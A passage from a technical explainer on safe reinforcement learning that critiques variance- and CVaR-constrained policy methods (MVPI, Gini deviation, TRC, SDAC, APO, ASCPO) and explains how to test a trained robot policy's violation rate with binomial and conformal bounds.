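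Adding a constant to every return leaves the variance unchanged but can make the estimate of its gradient much noisier. For a path that always returns 10, the term G²z is 100z. If a larger goal reward raises the return to 30, the term becomes 900z. The true variance gradient is zero in both cases, but random fluctuations in z have nine times the effect in the second.

Part of this noise is avoidable. Since z averages to zero, the same gradient can be written as

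∇Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²z],

in which a constant added to every return cancels out. With this form, a path with a fixed return contributes nothing, provided the estimate of the mean is accurate.

The second objection concerns penalties on the variance of single-step rewards. One such method, mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI), replaces each reward r with

r − λr² + 2λry,

where y is the policy's current mean reward per step. In the maze of Luo and colleagues, with λ = 0.2 and an untrained policy, a goal reward of 20 becomes about −61. Walking to the goal then gives a total of about −70, which still beats wandering around for 100 steps at −95. A goal reward of 40 becomes −281.5, so the best policy is to avoid the goal.

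#### The experiments

The maze has a short route to the goal through a square whose reward is randomly −15, −1 or 13, and a longer, safe route with no randomness. MVPI and a double-sampling method that penalizes total variance both found the safe route when the goal reward was 20, but neither found it when the goal reward was 40, even though the safe route's variance was still zero. The two-speed algorithm of Tamar and colleagues did not reach the goal in either version.

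In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft earns a reward of 100 for a successful landing, and Luo and colleagues added large random rewards for landing on the right side. None of the four variance methods learned a reasonable policy. Partway through training, one learned to land but soon lost the ability. In three simulated robot tasks with a noisy region, however, MVPI learned to avoid the noise.

#### The Gini deviation

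Luo and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, half the average distance between two independent episodes:

D = ½E|G₁ − G₂|.

For Route B, two episodes have an 18% chance of differing in cost by 100, so D is 9. Doubling every cost doubles both D and σ. To estimate the gradient, the program runs a batch of episodes, sorts them by return and weights each one using the gaps between neighboring returns. The calculation involves no squares, and a constant added to every return cancels out.

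The Gini method learned the safe route in both versions of the maze. In LunarLander its return was comparable to that of a method that ignores risk, and it landed on the left more often. It also did well in the robot tasks and was the only method that clearly moved forward when the noise decreased with distance. Its main drawback is that it needs a batch of 10 to 50 episodes before each round of updates.

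These results are good evidence that common variance methods are fragile, but weaker evidence that the variance itself causes the fragility, because the total-variance methods in the comparison estimated the gradient of E[G²] without subtracting the mean first. A comparison with the centered gradient would separate the effect of the variance from that of the uncentered estimate. Luo and colleagues also designed the tasks to expose risk-seeking behavior and did not test whether a policy met a stated probability of safety.

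The Gini deviation can support such a requirement, but at a price. For a cost X with mean μ, the average amount by which episodes exceed the mean, counting the others as zero, is at most D. Therefore

P(X ≥ μ + t) ≤ D/t,

and the constraint μ + kD ≤ d guarantees a violation rate of at most 1/k. A 95% requirement needs k = 20. If the cost is in fact Gaussian, D is 0.56σ, so the safety margin is 11.3 standard deviations, compared with 4.36 under Cantelli's rule. For Route B at 90%, both rules give exactly 100.

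With a Gini weight k of at most 1, a policy that lowers its cost in some episodes and never raises it can't get a worse score, so it isn't penalized for its first successes at avoiding a cost. But at k = 1 the upper bound on the violation rate is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Luo and colleagues used weights between 0.6 and 1.2 in the maze, landing and pendulum tasks. Such weights may help a policy learn, but any claim about its probability of safety would need separate evidence.

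### Diagnosing a failed run

A failed policy's behavior often shows why it failed, but the critic's estimates can be misleading. In *GIN*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied WCSAC to simulated driving and noted that when costs are rare, the estimated variance shrinks and CVaR approaches the mean. To address this, they added costs for predicted conflicts with other vehicles, so the learner gets a signal before a collision. They also warned that a very cautious risk level makes WCSAC overly pessimistic. The designer should therefore compare the critic's estimates with the total costs of new episodes before changing a weight.

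| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The return collapses during training | The variance term dominates the update; a per-step penalty has made good rewards negative; the estimated σ is close to zero | Compare the sizes of the mean and variance gradients; subtract the mean before squaring; inspect the modified rewards; add a small constant to the variance |
| The multiplier oscillates | The cost critic is inaccurate or slow to respond; the step size for λ is too large | Use a smaller step size for λ; improve the critic; adjust λ using complete recent episodes |
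| The policy does nothing | Inaction has no variance, and early attempts at the task add some; no useful policy can satisfy the constraint | Learn the task with a small penalty first, then raise it; try several starting policies; check whether any known policy satisfies the constraint |
| The variance is low but the cost is high | The objective penalizes spread without limiting the mean; the policy adds cost to cheap episodes; the critic has missed rare events | Require μ ≤ d as well; look for deliberate costs in cheap episodes; collect more data on the rare events |

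## Small, bounded updates under a mean-plus-deviation constraint

A multiplier oscillates partly because it rises only after the policy has gone over budget. Trust-region methods carry no multiplier over from one update to the next. Each update picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current policy and whose estimated μ + kσ is within budget. The learner therefore has to estimate the mean and standard deviation of cost for policies it has never run.

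### Estimates from the current policy's data

Suppose the parcel robot turns into the loading bay with probability p and, once there, drives fast with probability q. An episode costs 100 if the robot does both and 0 otherwise. The mean cost is 100pq and the second moment is 10,000pq. The current policy has p = q = 0.1, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 9.95.

An update surrogate assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the current one and changes only the actions taken there. The robot currently enters the bay with probability p = 0.1 and drives fast on a visit with probability q = 0.1, so raising either by 0.01 adds an estimated 0.1 to the mean cost. The surrogate leaves out the combined effect of raising both.

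That error grows with the distance between the policies. The table gives this distance as KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability. Each cell in the last three columns gives the estimate, then the true value.

| New p and q | KL divergence | Mean | Standard deviation | μ + 1.755σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.0005 | 1.20, 1.21 | 10.89, 10.93 | 20.3, 20.4 |
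| 0.2 | 0.037 | 3, 4 | 17.1, 19.6 | 32.9, 38.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 9, 25 | 28.6, 43.3 | 59.2, 101.0 |

With a budget of 35, the surrogate would wrongly accept the policy in the second row. A trust region that limits the KL divergence to 0.001 allows only the policy in the first row, where the estimate is nearly exact.

### The TRC update

TRC, the method of Kim and Oh, applies this idea to the Gaussian CVaR constraint. It extends CPO, which does the same for the mean cost. TRC trains one critic for the expected future cost V and another for the expected squared future cost M. Write r for an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Write A_C and A_M for the amounts by which the action raises V and M above their usual values in that state. The estimates for the new policy are

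mean: μ̂ = μ + E[Σ γᵗ r A_C]

second moment: M̂ = M + E[Σ γ²ᵗ r A_M],

where μ and M without hats are the current policy's values and the sums run over the steps of its episodes. The estimated standard deviation is √(M̂ − μ̂²).

Kim and Oh prove that the true second moment exceeds M̂ by at most a constant times D, the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The proof writes the second moment as a sum in which each step contributes c² + 2γcV(s′). Besides choosing different actions, a new policy alters this sum by changing the expected future cost V, by at most 2D/(1 − γ) times the largest value of V. It also changes how often the robot visits each state, by at most γ²D/(1 − γ²). A second theorem combines this result with CPO's bound on the mean to bound the Gaussian CVaR of the new policy. Its error term is divided by the new policy's standard deviation,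 so the bound is loosest for policies with the smallest standard deviation.

TRC drops the error terms and limits the KL divergence instead, because keeping the terms would force very small steps. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.001 in every state, D can be about 0.022. The error term for the mean is then 443 times the largest average change in expected cost that the new actions cause in any state. If the discounted budget is 2.5, that change must be below 0.006 for the error term to be smaller than the budget. Because TRC drops these terms, the theorems motivate the method but don't guarantee that its steps satisfy the constraint.

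Each round of training has these steps:

1. The program runs the current policy and updates the critics.
2. It approximates the return and the constraint by straight lines, and the KL divergence by a quadratic.
3. It finds the policy change with the highest estimated return that satisfies the constraint and stays inside the trust region.
4. If no such change exists, it ignores the return and lowers the estimated CVaR as far as the trust region allows. This is the recovery step.

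### A missing term in the variance estimate

The surrogate's error for the mean shrinks with the square of the policy change, so the estimate has the correct gradient at the current policy. Part of the error for the second moment shrinks only in proportion to the change, so ignoring that part can give the constraint the wrong gradient, however small the trust region.

Suppose an episode always incurs a cost of 10 on the first step and another cost of 10 on the second step with probability q. Ignoring discounting, the second moment is 100 + 300q. TRC's surrogate has a slope of 100 in q instead of 300, because at the second step it squares only the future cost, which is 10 or 0, and omits the product of that cost with the cost already incurred.

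At q = 0.5, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 5, so the score μ + 1.755σ is 23.8. Raising q to 0.6 increases the true score to 24.6, but the surrogate predicts a fall to 19.5. If the budget is 19, the policy is over budget, and the recovery step raises q, which makes the cost of 20 more likely. The policy ends near q = 1, where the score is 20 and still over budget. A policy with q = 0 would have met the constraint with a score of 10.

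The remedy is to record the discounted cost incurred so far, P, and add 2γᵗ P r A_C to each step's term in the second moment. In the example, this restores the missing slope of 200. Omitting the term makes no difference when the robot has incurred no cost before its risky choices, as in the loading bay. The omission matters most in tasks where cost builds up gradually.

Like the Gaussian critic, the critic for M can underestimate. Its loss, (√M − √target)², is minimized when √M equals the average of the targets' square roots. At the start of Route B, the target is 10,000 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest, so √M becomes 10 and M becomes 100 instead of 1,000. The mean is 10, so the estimated variance is 100 − 10² = 0. A squared-error loss on M itself would give the correct value.

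### TRC in simulation and on a robot

Kim and Oh tested TRC in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot. Each robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding eight hazard areas. Kim and Oh set α to 0.125, which gives k = 1.65, almost exactly the Gaussian value for a 95% requirement. The baselines were CPO and four Lagrangian methods, three of them with CVaR constraints. Kim and Oh trained the two mean-constrained baselines at three different limits and reported the best result for each.

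On the point-robot task, TRC averaged 0.003 hazard violations per step and CPO averaged 0.020, both within the limit of 0.025. Only TRC's CVaR was within the limit, at 0.017 compared with 0.058 for CPO. This was also true of CVaR on the other two tasks, where only TRC stayed within the limit.

However, Kim and Oh computed these CVaR values from the Gaussian formula. A mean of 0.003 and a CVaR of 0.017 imply a standard deviation of about 0.0085. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation would be negative about 36% of the time, but a count of violations can't be negative. With the worst-case coefficient, 2.65, TRC's CVaR could be as high as 0.024 to 0.028 on the three tasks. The reported figures therefore don't show whether its true CVaR was within the limit.

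Kim and Oh also tested policies on a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot. They trained the policies in simulation and then, without further training, ran each one for ten episodes among real obstacles.

| Method | Episodes that ended in a collision | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| TRC | 0 of 10 | 12.5 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 3.2 |
| WCSAC | 0 of 10 | −0.6 |

WCSAC avoided collisions but made no useful progress. TRC avoided collisions and made good progress, but a policy with a 10% chance of colliding in each episode would also complete ten episodes without a collision about 35% of the time.

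The paper's headline 1.93-fold improvement over the second-best method is the average of the ratios for the four robots. The ratio for the Jackal is 3.91, and the average for the other three is 1.27.

### Recovering from several violations at once

SDAC, the later method by Kim and colleagues, handles several constraints at once. A walking robot, for example, may have to stay upright, keep its body off the ground and place its feet on time. If its first policy violates all three constraints, there may be no nearby policy that satisfies them all. Earlier methods worked on only one violated constraint per update, which could make the others worse.

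SDAC's recovery step sets a target for every constraint. For a violated constraint, the target is a reduction equal to the excess over the budget plus some slack, or the largest reduction the trust region allows, whichever is smaller. A constraint that is well within budget may rise a little. SDAC then solves a quadratic program for the smallest policy change that meets all the targets under the linear approximations, and scales the change down if it leaves the trust region. Capping the targets keeps a constraint with large gradients from dominating the update.

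Kim and colleagues prove that, with a small enough trust region, repeated recovery steps satisfy all the constraints in finite time. The proof assumes that at least one policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, that the gradients change smoothly, and that each constraint is convex in the policy's parameters. They defend the convexity assumption as common in multi-task learning research.

A mean-plus-deviation constraint can violate that assumption even with a single parameter, because the score can rise when a policy first begins to avoid a cost. If a policy avoids a cost of 30 with probability p, then at k = 1.755 its score rises until p reaches 25% and meets a budget of 25 only when p exceeds 83%. If p starts below 25%, the recovery step lowers it toward zero, and the policy never meets the budget.

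SDAC uses the same surrogate for the second moment as TRC, so it also leaves out the product with past costs. Kim and colleagues state that the gradients of the surrogates equal those of the true constraints, but the two-step example shows that they can differ for the standard deviation.

### Multi-step quantile targets

SDAC avoids TRC's square-root loss by training a quantile critic and computing the mean and second moment from the quantiles. Targets that use more recorded steps have less bias from the critic's own errors than one-step targets, but more random noise.

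SDAC blends the two by working backward through each recorded episode:

1. It takes the target distribution for step t + 1, multiplies every value by γ and adds the cost of step t.
2. It mixes the result with the one-step target for step t. A weight w between 0 and 1 sets the share of the longer target. The program also multiplies that share by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's, because the data may come from an earlier policy.
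3. It sorts the values, adds up their weights and keeps 50 evenly spaced quantiles, which saves memory.
4. It moves back to step t − 1 and repeats. Once every step has a target distribution, it trains the critic on all of them.

Kim and colleagues prove that repeating the exact version of this update leads to the true distribution, given unlimited quantiles. In their two-state test problem, the distance between the learned and true distributions after 25 rounds was 2.84 with one-step targets, 0.92 at w = 0.9, and 1.11 at w = 1, where noise slowed learning.

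The critic has only 25 quantiles, so it too can miss rare events. For Route B, two quantiles are 100 and the other 23 are 0, which gives a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 27.1 instead of 10 and 30.

### What SDAC's experiments measured

Kim and colleagues report two main results, only one of which involves the standard deviation. Across four Safety Gym tasks, SDAC averaged 1.78 times fewer constraint violations than the second-best method. In these tasks, a point robot or a car had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The baselines were CPO, WCSAC with a quantile critic, an off-policy version of TRC, and CVPO, which first finds an improved set of action probabilities and then fits the policy to it. Kim and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds.

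The 1.78 figure is for α = 0.25, which gives k = 1.27. At that setting, SDAC kept its average cost within the limit on all four tasks, and its rewards were in the middle or upper ranks. But the 1.78 figure includes violations from all of training, so it is not the final policy's violation rate. For k = 1.27, the Gaussian rule predicts that 10% of episodes go over budget, and Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that no more than 38% do.

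The budget also applies to the discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, the limit of 0.025 per step becomes a discounted budget of 2.5. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that entered a hazard at step 400 and stayed for 150 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, would have a discounted cost of 1.4, which is within the budget. Its total cost would be 150, six times the 25 that the per-step limit implies for the whole episode.

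SDAC also needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the second-best method to satisfy all the constraints in walking tasks. (TRC's 1.93 is an unrelated ratio of scores.) Kim and colleagues trained two four-legged robots and one two-legged robot to follow speed commands, with limits on body tilt, body height and foot timing. They set α = 1 for every method that uses a risk level, which makes k zero and removes the standard deviation from the constraints. The result is therefore evidence for the recovery step under mean constraints only.

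WCSAC's cost in Safety Gym barely changed with α. Kim and colleagues say this is because WCSAC constrains the average of a risk measure over states instead of the risk of the total cost. They attribute the weaker safety of the off-policy TRC to its lack of a quantile critic, but in their own comparison on the point-robot goal task, the quantile critic helped reward more than safety. Adding only the quantile critic to TRC left the cost above the limit. Adding only a different form of the surrogate, which evaluates actions drawn from the new policy instead of reweighting old ones, lowered the cost quickly but gave the lowest reward.

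Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not a coherent risk measure. They write that their constraint may reduce uncertainty rather than risk, although violations fell in their experiments.

### APO's guarantee that the score never falls

*Absolute Policy Optimization* (APO) maximizes J − k Var, the expected return minus k times its variance, without a cost budget. Zhao and colleagues treat this score as a lower bound that most episodes should exceed, and state in their main theorem that it never decreases from one update to the next.

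The proof builds a function that is never higher than the true score of any policy and equals the true score at the current policy. If an update maximizes this function, then

new score ≥ function at new policy ≥ function at current policy = current score.

To build the function, Zhao and colleagues need a lower bound on the mean of the new policy's return and an upper bound on its variance. The lower bound comes from the theory behind CPO. For the upper bound, they treat the variance within starting states and the variance between them separately. They write the variance within starting states using Sobel's formula, which expresses the variance of a return as a discounted sum of one-step variances, and then bound how much each one-step variance and the frequency of each state can change. For the variance between starting states, they bound the change in each state's expected return.

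The printed proof contains an error that can be fixed. Let A be the amount by which a step turns out better than expected under the old policy, and H the change in that amount under the new policy. The proof replaces the average of A × H with the average of A multiplied by the largest absolute value of H. Suppose A is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and H is 0.1 when A is 1 and −0.1 when A is −1. The average of A × H is then 0.1, but the replacement gives 0 because the average of A is 0. Using the average absolute value of A instead fixes the error, and the theorem then holds for a slightly more conservative function.

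The theorem guarantees only that the score doesn't fall, which is also true of a policy that never changes. The exact function penalizes large changes heavily. With the experiments' settings of γ = 0.99, k = 7 and a KL limit of 0.02, one of its terms can subtract about 3,500 times the largest one-step variance. A step at the KL limit would have to raise the expected return by more than this to be worthwhile.

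### From APO's theorem to its program

The program that Zhao and colleagues run therefore departs from the theorem in four ways.

| In the theorem | In the program | The stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty terms for KL divergence | A limit on the average KL divergence | The penalties often lead to very small steps |
| The largest value over all states | An average over states | Training is more stable and gives better results |
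| A computed bound on H | A tuned constant | H is bounded when rewards are, and the constant performed better |
| A factor for the starting states, equal to 1 | A tuned constant | It performed better |

The changes were made for practical reasons, and Zhao and colleagues tested one of them, replacing the computed bound for H with a tuned constant. On the Atari game Riverraid and a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a ball, the constant led more consistently to a high return. But a constant preserves the guarantee only if it is at least as large as the true bound, and one tuned for return may not be. An average can also hide a large increase in risk at a rarely visited state. With these changes, an update can therefore lower the true score.

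Fixing H at a constant h also changes what the penalty depends on. The within-state part of the variance estimate then depends on the new policy only through the average of A² + 2hA. The 2hA term offsets some of the reward for improving the return, and the A² term penalizes actions whose immediate outcomes are surprising, whether good or bad.

This can miss a risky choice whose consequences come later. Suppose Routes A and B have the same expected return, but only Route B's return varies. The surprise comes one step after the robot chooses Route B, when it finds out whether there are forklifts and has no choice left to make. The choice itself brings no surprise, so the quantity A is zero for both routes. The program's variance estimate is then the same for both, and the penalty gives the robot no reason to prefer Route A.

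### APO's results

Zhao and colleagues compared APO with three standard algorithms, TRPO, PPO and A2C, on 62 Atari games. APO extends TRPO, a trust-region method that corresponds to k = 0. PPO and A2C are policy gradient methods. The table shows the number of games on which each algorithm came first over the last 100 rounds of training.

| Measure | APO | PPO | TRPO | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
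| Average return | 29 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst return | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

APO also came first on 9 of 12 simulated robot tasks by either measure. It took less than 5% longer to train than TRPO. A variant called PAPO, which takes several gradient steps per update and stops when the KL divergence reaches its limit, did even better on the hardest robot tasks.

The comparison with TRPO is the most informative, because the two algorithms differ mainly in the variance terms. It suggests that those terms help in many games, but APO has extra constants to tune, and a count of wins doesn't show how large the differences were. APO's lead was also no greater for the worst return than for the average, although it should be if the method specifically protects against bad episodes.

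Zhao and colleagues varied k only on Riverraid, where a moderate value did best. They explain that a small k gives little control over bad episodes, while a large k discourages exploration and can trap the policy in a local optimum. None of the experiments tested whether returns exceeded J − k Var in the guaranteed share of episodes.

### Limiting the largest single-step cost

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO) moves the variance into a safety constraint. Zhao and colleagues require μ + kσ² ≤ d, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the largest single-step cost. The guarantee again depends on the smallest variance of any available policy. An earlier method, SCPO, limited only the mean of the largest cost, so long-tailed costs could still exceed the limit fairly often.

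Constraining every step separately would take a lot of computation, growing almost with the cube of the episode length. Constraining the maximum, written as a sum of increases, avoids this. Zhao and colleagues note that reachability analysis, a technique from control theory, computes the maximum directly but lacks comparable error bounds for learned policies.

The sum must be undiscounted, or it would no longer equal the maximum. Bounds such as TRC's and APO's divide by powers of 1 − γ, so they become infinite at γ = 1. A finite episode needs a different argument. If two policies' action probabilities differ by at most D in every state, then after t steps the probabilities of being in each state differ by at most tD. Let ε be the largest average change in expected future cost that the new actions cause in any state. The surrogate's error at that step is at most 2tDε, and over an episode of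 h steps the errors add up to at most

h(h − 1)Dε.

This is finite but large. For 1,000 steps and D = 0.01, it is about 10,000ε.

A designer who adapts a discounted proof to this case should check that its error term stays finite. Replacing t with 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted sum, for example, gives a term proportional to

(γ − γʰ)/(1 − γ)².

As γ approaches 1, the numerator shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, but the denominator shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)². The term therefore grows without limit for any episode longer than one step, so it provides no guarantee for an undiscounted maximum.

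Zhao and colleagues trained ASCPO on a range of simulated robot locomotion tasks and report that it handled single-step constraints much better than existing methods. However, testing its stated probability requires a limit above zero. Costs are never negative, so if d = 0, the mean constraint alone requires every cost to be zero. Adding kσ² then rules out no further policies, whatever the value of k, so a comparison at that limit can only show which method comes closer to zero cost.

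When the limit is positive, k affects how often high costs can occur. Suppose the largest cost in an episode is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.05. The mean constraint alone allows p up to 5%. With k = 7, the constraint becomes p + 7p(1 − p) ≤ 0.05, which allows p up to only 0.63%. An experimenter could train policies at this limit and compare the share of episodes whose largest cost exceeds it with the share the formula allows.

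## Testing whether the trained policy meets the requirement

The designer can test a policy, however it was trained, by running it and counting the episodes that go over budget. The fraction of episodes over budget directly estimates the probability that the requirement limits. This test needs no critic, risk weight or assumption about the shape of the cost distribution, but it needs enough episodes for a reliable estimate.

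### The procedure

1. Before testing, write down the budget, the largest acceptable violation rate, the number of episodes and the number of violations with which the policy still passes.
2. Freeze the policy and everything else that affects its actions, such as the scaling of its sensor readings or a filter that blocks dangerous commands.
3. Run fresh episodes under deployment conditions, with starting states and random seeds that played no part in training or in choosing the policy.
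4. Add up the cost of each complete episode without discounting, and record its return.
5. Report the violation rate with an upper confidence bound, the CVaR and the average return.

If the simulator stops an episode at the first collision, the recorded total leaves out any cost that would have followed. The designer should let such episodes continue or count them as violations.

The return matters because a robot that never moves can pass most safety tests. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) found that two of their comparison methods had long safety guarantees on drone tasks mainly because they kept the drone in place.

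### How many episodes

If a policy goes over budget with probability p, then n independent episodes all stay within budget with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%. A policy with a violation rate of 5% or more would therefore rarely complete 59 episodes without a violation, so a designer who observes this can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The confidence level reflects how often the test would wrongly pass a policy, not the probability that this particular policy is safe.

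Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the upper bound after n clean episodes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% takes 299 test episodes without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A run of 100 episodes without a violation shows only that the rate is below about 3%.

A test that allows no violations also fails many good policies. A policy with a true rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 episodes without a violation. Longer tests can allow a few violations. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives the exact bound for this case, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. After x violations in n episodes, the upper bound is the rate p at which x or fewer violations would occur with a probability of 5%:

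Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to x,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. Statistical software gives the answer as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

| Violations allowed | Episodes needed for a rate below 5% | Episodes needed for a rate below 1% | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 1% passes the 5% test |
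|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 93% |

Suppose the parcel robot goes over budget in 2 of 100 episodes. The observed rate is 2%, but the upper bound is 6.2%, so the test does not support a rate below 5%. With one violation, the bound would be 4.7%.

The usual confidence interval, an estimate plus or minus a margin of error, relies on a Gaussian approximation that works badly when violations are rare. After a run with no violations, the interval has zero width, however short the run was. *Confidence intervals*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, gives an example with 4 defective items in a sample of 20. The exact 90% interval for the defect rate runs from 7.1% to 40.1%, while the Gaussian interval has an upper limit of 34.7%.

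The designer also has to decide whether to presume the policy safe or unsafe until the data show otherwise. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) describes a test of whether a detector works at least 95% of the time, which rejects the detector only if it fails 4 or more of 20 trials. A detector that works 80% of the time passes this test 41% of the time. A safety test run this way would presume the policy safe, and would be easier to pass with fewer trials. Requiring the upper bound to be below the limit presumes the policy unsafe.

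### What the count assumes

The binomial bound assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose that in 10% of shifts, forklifts occupy the loading bay for the whole shift. A designer who runs all 59 episodes of Route B in one shift has a 90% chance of seeing no violations, even though the long-run violation rate is 10%. The test has effectively sampled only one shift, so the designer should run each episode in a different shift.

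It also assumes that the designer fixed the length of the test in advance. A designer might instead respond to a violation in the first 59 episodes by continuing to 93, then to 124 and 153, using the table at each stage. A policy with a true violation rate of 5% would then pass at one of these stages about 11% of the time, more than twice the intended 5%.

Choosing the best of many policies by their results on the test episodes causes a larger error. Suppose 20 training runs produce 20 policies, each with a true rate of 5%. If their tests are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one policy completes 59 clean episodes. Running all 20 on the same starting states and seeds correlates their results, which may lower that figure, but the designer can't tell by how much. The same problem arises when the designer compares saved versions of one policy or tunes the risk weight on the test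 set.

The simplest remedy is to choose the policy on one set of episodes and test only that policy on a new set. Alternatively, the designer can divide the 5% error allowance by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each then needs 117 clean episodes instead of 59, and the bound holds for whichever the designer picks, even if the results are correlated.

### A bound on CVaR

Like the violation rate, the sample CVaR at level 0.1 can miss rare events. A bound on the true CVaR requires an upper limit on the cost.

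Suppose no episode can cost more than 1,000, and the highest cost in 299 test episodes is 20. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of all episodes cost more than 20. In the worst case, all of those cost 1,000. They make up a tenth of the worst 10% of episodes, so CVaR could be as high as

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118.

The test supports a violation rate below 1% with a budget of 25, but it does not show that the policy is tail-safe. Showing that with this simple bound would take about 5,900 episodes with no cost above 20. A lower maximum cost would reduce the number of episodes needed.

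### Why sample moments do not give a guarantee

Cantelli's inequality holds only for the true mean and standard deviation, so a designer cannot avoid long tests by putting the sample values into it.

Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and no cost otherwise, and the requirement is that at most 0.05% of episodes exceed a budget of 25. The policy exceeds the budget in 0.1% of episodes, twice the allowed rate. Its true mean cost is 1 and its true standard deviation is 31.6. The requirement gives k = 44.7, so the mean plus k standard deviations is 1,414, and the policy should fail by a wide margin.

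A test of 100 episodes misses the costly event 90% of the time. The sample mean and variance are then both zero, so the estimated score is 0 for every value of k. When the event does occur, the estimate is more than three times the true score. A single occurrence, for example, gives a sample mean of 10, a sample standard deviation of 100 and a score of 4,481.

The error of a sample variance depends on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) uses it to work out how far a sample variance may be from the true variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and an estimate of its variance from 100 samples has a typical error of 14%. The policy above has a kurtosis of about 998, so the typical error with the same number of samples is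 316%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100,000 episodes. A known upper limit on the kurtosis would make a guarantee possible, but the designer can't find one from a sample of zeros.

#### An inequality for estimated moments

Saw, Yang and Mo proved a version of Chebyshev's inequality for sample moments in 1984. Chebyshev's inequality is the two-sided relative of Cantelli's and limits how often a quantity is far from its mean in either direction. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, restate the 1984 result and extend it to several quantities at once. Write m and s for the sample mean and standard deviation of n episodes, and X for the cost of the next one. Then

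P(|X − m| ≥ ks) ≤ ⌊(n + 1)(n² − 1 + nk²)/(n²k²)⌋ / (n + 1),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

The proof treats the n test episodes and the next one as a single group of n + 1. If we measure each cost's distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation, the squares of these distances add up to n + 1. At most (n + 1)/h² episodes can therefore be h or more standard deviations from the mean. The next episode is equally likely to be any member of the group, so its chance of being that far away is at most ⌊(n + 1)/h²⌋/(n + 1). Algebra then converts distances from the group's mean into distances from m.

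For a 95% requirement and 100 test episodes, k has to be about 4.5, compared with 4.36 in Cantelli's inequality. With more episodes, k approaches 4.47 rather than 4.36 because the bound covers deviations both above and below the mean.

Although k increases only slightly, the inequality still requires a long test. The bound is never lower than 1/(n + 1), so a 95% requirement needs at least 19 episodes and a 99% requirement at least 99. The inequality also requires s to be greater than zero, so it cannot be applied to the sample of 100 zeros. The probability it bounds is averaged over all the samples the designer might have drawn, as well as over the next episode. It does not bound the violation rate of the policy that produced this sample, which is why 19 episodes can be enough when the binomial bound needs 59. When the budget is fixed, counting violations is simpler and supports a stronger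 statement, one about the violation rate of the tested policy.

Zhao and colleagues cite the 1984 paper for the probability attached to their variance-penalized score, but they define the score with the true mean and variance. Someone who computes the score from test episodes can't use the stated probability without allowing for estimation error.

### Differences between training and deployment

A policy can meet its training constraint and still fail the test because the two measure different things.

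Zhao and colleagues state a probability for the discounted return, so an experimenter checking their formula should discount the test returns too. A designer with a budget for the whole episode needs to test undiscounted costs. A policy can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Averaging a critic's estimates of future risk over recorded states does not give the risk of an episode's total. A violation rate per step can also mislead. Ma and colleagues measure safety in their longer simulations by the fraction of steps that violate a constraint. If episodes last 100 steps, a rate of 1% could mean that 1% of episodes are unsafe throughout or that every episode has one unsafe step.

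*Random and deterministic actions.* The test should use the same rule for choosing actions as the deployed robot. Many algorithms train a policy that chooses actions at random, and developers then deploy it so that it always takes its most probable action. Suppose the robot takes Route B 40% of the time and each of two safe routes 30% of the time, and goes over budget in 4% of episodes. If it is deployed to take only its most probable route, it always takes Route B, and the rate rises to 10%.

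Testing a policy in a simulator bounds its violation rate only in that simulator. Suppose the simulator is accurate except that it omits a situation, such as a wet floor, that occurs in 2% of real episodes. After 100 simulated episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound of 2.95% covers only the other 98% of real episodes. If the robot always violates the constraint on a wet floor, the real violation rate could be as high as 0.98 × 2.95% + 2%, or about 4.9%.

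### A certificate from conformal prediction

A formal certificate is a proved bound on the probability of safety, together with the assumptions behind the proof. Ma and colleagues' conformal safety analysis produces one for a policy in an environment with unknown dynamics. The certificate bounds the probability that any state in an episode of K steps breaks a safety rule, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. To apply the method to a cost budget, the designer would have to include the accumulated cost in the state.

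The method has five steps:

1. It trains a neural network to predict the next state, and chains the predictions together to forecast an episode from its starting state.
2. It runs the policy for 1,000 calibration episodes and records how far the forecasts are from the real states.
3. It uses these errors to choose a margin around the forecast.
4. It draws 2,000 new starting states and checks, for each one, whether every state within the margin of the forecast is safe.
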